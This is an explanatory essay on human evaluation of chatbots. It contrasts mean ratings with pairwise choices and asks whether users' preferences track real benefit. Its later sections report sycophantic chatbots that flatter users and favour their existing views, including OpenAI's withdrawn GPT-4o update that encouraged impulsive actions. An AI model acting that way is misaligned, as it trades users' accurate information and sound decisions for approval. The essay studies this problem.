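Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, made this part of a general objection to averaging ratings. At the time, researchers who compared text-writing systems usually had online workers rate samples from each system, then ranked the systems by average score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that averaging across people is sound if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and on the score for each. Researchers can approximate this agreement in translation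 by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version. For stories or open-ended conversations, people may disagree about the best response.

They also object that the steps on a rating scale may be unequal, and that rounding can reverse a small difference. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. A system that occasionally produces offensive text could win most comparisons between single texts and still be unusable.

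Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, leaves the weighing to each person. People read several texts from two systems and then state the percentage chance that one system writes better than the other. The researchers average these percentages and test whether the result differs from 50%.

In their main experiment, 90 online workers read stories by a human and by four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. From smallest to largest, the versions were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The workers judged the stories using both the new method and ratings from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each version to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to ada, and to have no preference between the human and davinci.

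| First writer against second | Expected result | Average stated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada against human | Human better | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage against ada | Babbage better | 69% | 0.64 |
| Curie against babbage | Curie better | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci against curie | Davinci better | 58% | 0.24 (not significant) |
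| Human against davinci | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The paper used a significance threshold of 0.10, at which the new method recovered all five expected results and the ratings recovered two. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the new method recovers four, because it no longer separates ada from the human. The ratings recover three, because they no longer separate the human from davinci, and no difference was expected between those two.

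In the two comparisons where the ratings didn't differ significantly, the difference was also in the expected direction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that low power can't explain these two results, because every test had power close to 1 at a significance threshold of 0.001. However, they calculated power from the observed effects, and a result that isn't significant even at 0.10 can't have observed power near 1 at a much stricter threshold.

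The expected results are also uncertain. They are based on the sizes of the models and on an earlier study in which people couldn't tell davinci's writing from a human's, but readers who can't identify the author may still prefer one text to the other. The effects of rounding largely cancel out when ratings are spread over several points.

So this experiment is weak evidence that averaging ratings misleads researchers in practice, though the theoretical objection still holds. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the alternative doesn't measure how large a preference is, and people may differ in how readily they state extreme percentages. In the running example, participants already do the weighing themselves when they make the final choice.

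### What a 60% share can hide

A 60% share for B could come from a slight preference that everyone shares or from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. If each person makes only one choice, recruiting more people doesn't help distinguish the two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much preferences vary between users without information about who gave which answer.

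Repeated choices can separate the two cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare the chance that two different people disagree with the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. In terms of each person's own probability of choosing B, their result is:

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 × variance of the individual probabilities

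The table applies this to four populations in which B gets 60% of the choices.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses B 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose B and 40% always choose A | 48% | 0% |
| Individual probabilities vary, with an ICC of 0.3 | 48% | 34% |
| 20% always choose B and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% |

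If sixty people chose twice, about 29 would change their answer in the first population and none in the second, so the team could easily tell the two apart. Intermediate cases are harder to distinguish. If 20 of the sixty changed their answer, the 95% confidence interval would run from 23% to 46%, almost reaching the 48% expected in the first population. A "no preference" option would identify the last population directly, because 80% of its members would choose it.

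The formula assumes the second choice is a fresh judgment. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes their tastes look more fixed than they are. Having people choose again after new conversations on similar tasks would help, although differences between the tasks could cause some people to switch. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

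Repeated choices can also show how strong a preference is, because someone who chooses A nine times out of ten probably prefers it more strongly than someone who chooses it six times out of ten. Suppose that people in the hundred-person example choose their favourite 73% of the time when they see a one-point difference and 88% of the time when they see a two-point difference, which is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. B then gets 0.60 × 73% + 0.40 × 12%, or about 49% of the choices, so A has both the higher mean rating and more of the choices. If people choose more consistently, at 88% and 98%, B gets about 54% of the choices and the two measures disagree again. Noisier choices follow the mean ratings more closely because people who only slightly prefer B often pick A.

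The overall share therefore can't show which agent has the higher average value to users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that with one comparison per user, some loss is unavoidable in certain populations, whatever voting rule the researchers use. Suppose a person picks an option they value at 1 over one they value at 0 about 99% of the time. In the least favourable population, the best option then provides about 2.5 times the average value of the one the rule selects, though typical losses could be much smaller. The worst-case loss shrinks towards zero as choices become noisier, for the reason given above.

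Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeats for each user and task needs to grow only with the logarithm of one over the gap in average value. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats instead of doubling the total. Their results cover only this growth rate and assume that the noise level is known, so they don't give a sample size for a study of sixty people. They also show that existing data are far from this design. An early Arena data set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

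The graded question described earlier is a cheaper option, if people's answers are informative. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) uses the term "price of ignoring intensities" for the worst-case loss from recording only the order of people's preferences.

### Do individual users have their own rankings?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from the 115 Arena users in an early data set who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked 20 models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.043 when they computed the rankings with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.432 when they used Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

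Much of this disagreement could be noise. The users submitted 59 different requests on average, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, a ranking from six votes per model would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.4 to 0.6. By this rough calculation, a correlation of 0.432 is compatible with users who largely agree.

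The figure of 0.043 is harder to interpret. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.043 and 0.432 must come from the methods. The Bradley–Terry estimates may have been unstable with so few votes. For example, a model that wins all of its two or three comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry score unless the analyst adds a constraint. This explanation is more likely than Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo ratings smooth individual preferences towards the overall ranking. Each user's Elo ratings came only from that user's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards equal scores.

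A good way to measure the noise would be to divide each user's votes at random, rank the models from each half, and see whether a user's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled other users' rankings. Gârbacea and colleagues don't report a split-half check like this. They report that a user's topics and writing style helped predict that user's Elo ratings, reducing the error by 35% compared with assuming that everyone was average. But they measured this on 18 users and chose the prediction model by its performance on the same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated. Users surely differ to some extent, but these data don't show by how much.

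### Preference and benefit

Even when ratings and choices agree, the agent that people like better may not be the one that helps them more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured both how much people liked a chatbot and how much it helped them. A sycophantic chatbot here is one that flatters users and favours arguments for what they already think. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

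The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than deciding alone did. In the sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the effect fell to 0.03 standard deviations.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Compared with the ordinary version, the sycophantic one scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and people chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often. The difference in choices was significant only at the 0.10 level, even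 with nearly 9,000 choices.

The ratings and choices therefore agreed in direction, but they barely reflected a change that removed most of the chatbot's effect on decisions. A study of sixty people would almost certainly have missed the difference. The same questions more easily detected the difference between an older and a newer model, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness.

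In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone, and the sycophantic version mentioned the right answer less often. Most tasks had no correct answer. In those, people became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but that doesn't mean they decided better.

In medicine, clinical guidelines provide a standard that doesn't depend on what patients like. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 people on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same diagnosis. One recommended treatments that followed the guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended treatments that are common locally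 but go against the guidelines, such as antibiotics.

Across the three cases, 54% of people said that in at least two they would accept the advice that went against the guidelines. This wasn't significantly different from half, but it combined two groups that leaned opposite ways. Among people with a university degree, 64% mostly chose the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those without one. Individuals were also somewhat consistent in their choices. 34% of people chose the same chatbot all three times (23% chose the one recommending local treatments and 11% the one following the guidelines), whereas independent coin tosses would give 25%.

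Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the guideline advice with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time 85% mostly chose it. The same treatment had become more acceptable, though its medical value hadn't changed. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two phases, and nobody was deciding about a real illness, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

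Asking for ratings might not have avoided the problem. Some people in the first phase described the chatbot that recommended local treatments as smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were nearly identical apart from the treatment. These people might also have rated that chatbot higher on questionnaires about competence and empathy.

A company can make the same mistake with far more data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users before the release, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert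 testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

In this case, a simple kind of rating and a paired preference both favoured the worse model, so their agreement was misleading. The company had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly users preferred the update.

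OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Preferences can change quickly with experience. Shi and colleagues found that after a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70% of people who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

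People may also like a bad answer because they don't know it is wrong. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a trial registered in May, would test this with 800 people. They answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers, which may be right or wrong and may agree or disagree with their own. Half learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. If wrong answers that agree with people get high ratings only from those who don't yet know the correct answer, the ratings reflect mistaken beliefs about accuracy. If those who already know it also rate these answers highly, people value agreement for its own sake.

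### How to report a disagreement

A team that collects both ratings and choices can prepare for a conflict between them:

1. Before collecting data, name the primary measure and explain how it fits the decision. If that measure is the mean rating, say why it is reasonable to treat people's points as comparable.
2. Publish both results with confidence intervals, even if they agree.
3. Publish a table that shows how people's rating differences relate to their choices.
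4. If the agents could affect health, money or the accuracy of people's work, measure that outcome separately.

The table below shows one possible result for the running example. It matches the mean difference of 0.3 points, the standard deviation of 1.2 and the 36 to 24 vote.

| Ratings | Chose A | Chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher by 2 or more | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A higher by 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
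| Same rating | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| B higher by 1 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| B higher by 2 or more | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **24** | **36** | **60** |

Of the 40 people who rated the two agents differently, 26 rated B higher. B also had the higher mean rating, and more people preferred it. Only five people preferred the agent they had rated lower, and the 20 who rated the agents equally split almost evenly between them.

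When the mean rating and the vote favor different agents, counting how many people rated each agent higher helps to explain why. If more people rated the winner of the vote higher, a minority with strong preferences is probably responsible for the difference in means, as in the hundred-person example. If more people rated the other agent higher, either the people who gave equal ratings decided the vote or many people chose the agent they had rated lower. In the latter case, the choice may reflect something the rating question didn't cover, and the team should look at the reasons people gave.

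For the hundred-person example, the report could read: "60 of 100 people chose B (95% CI 50% to 69%), but A's mean rating was 0.2 points higher (95% CI −0.1 to 0.5), because the 40 people who chose A rated it two points higher and the 60 who chose B rated it one point higher." If the team had named the choices as its primary measure, it would favour B but note that the evidence is borderline. Switching everyone to B would give four in ten users an agent they rate two points lower, which is a good reason to keep A available if the team can afford to.
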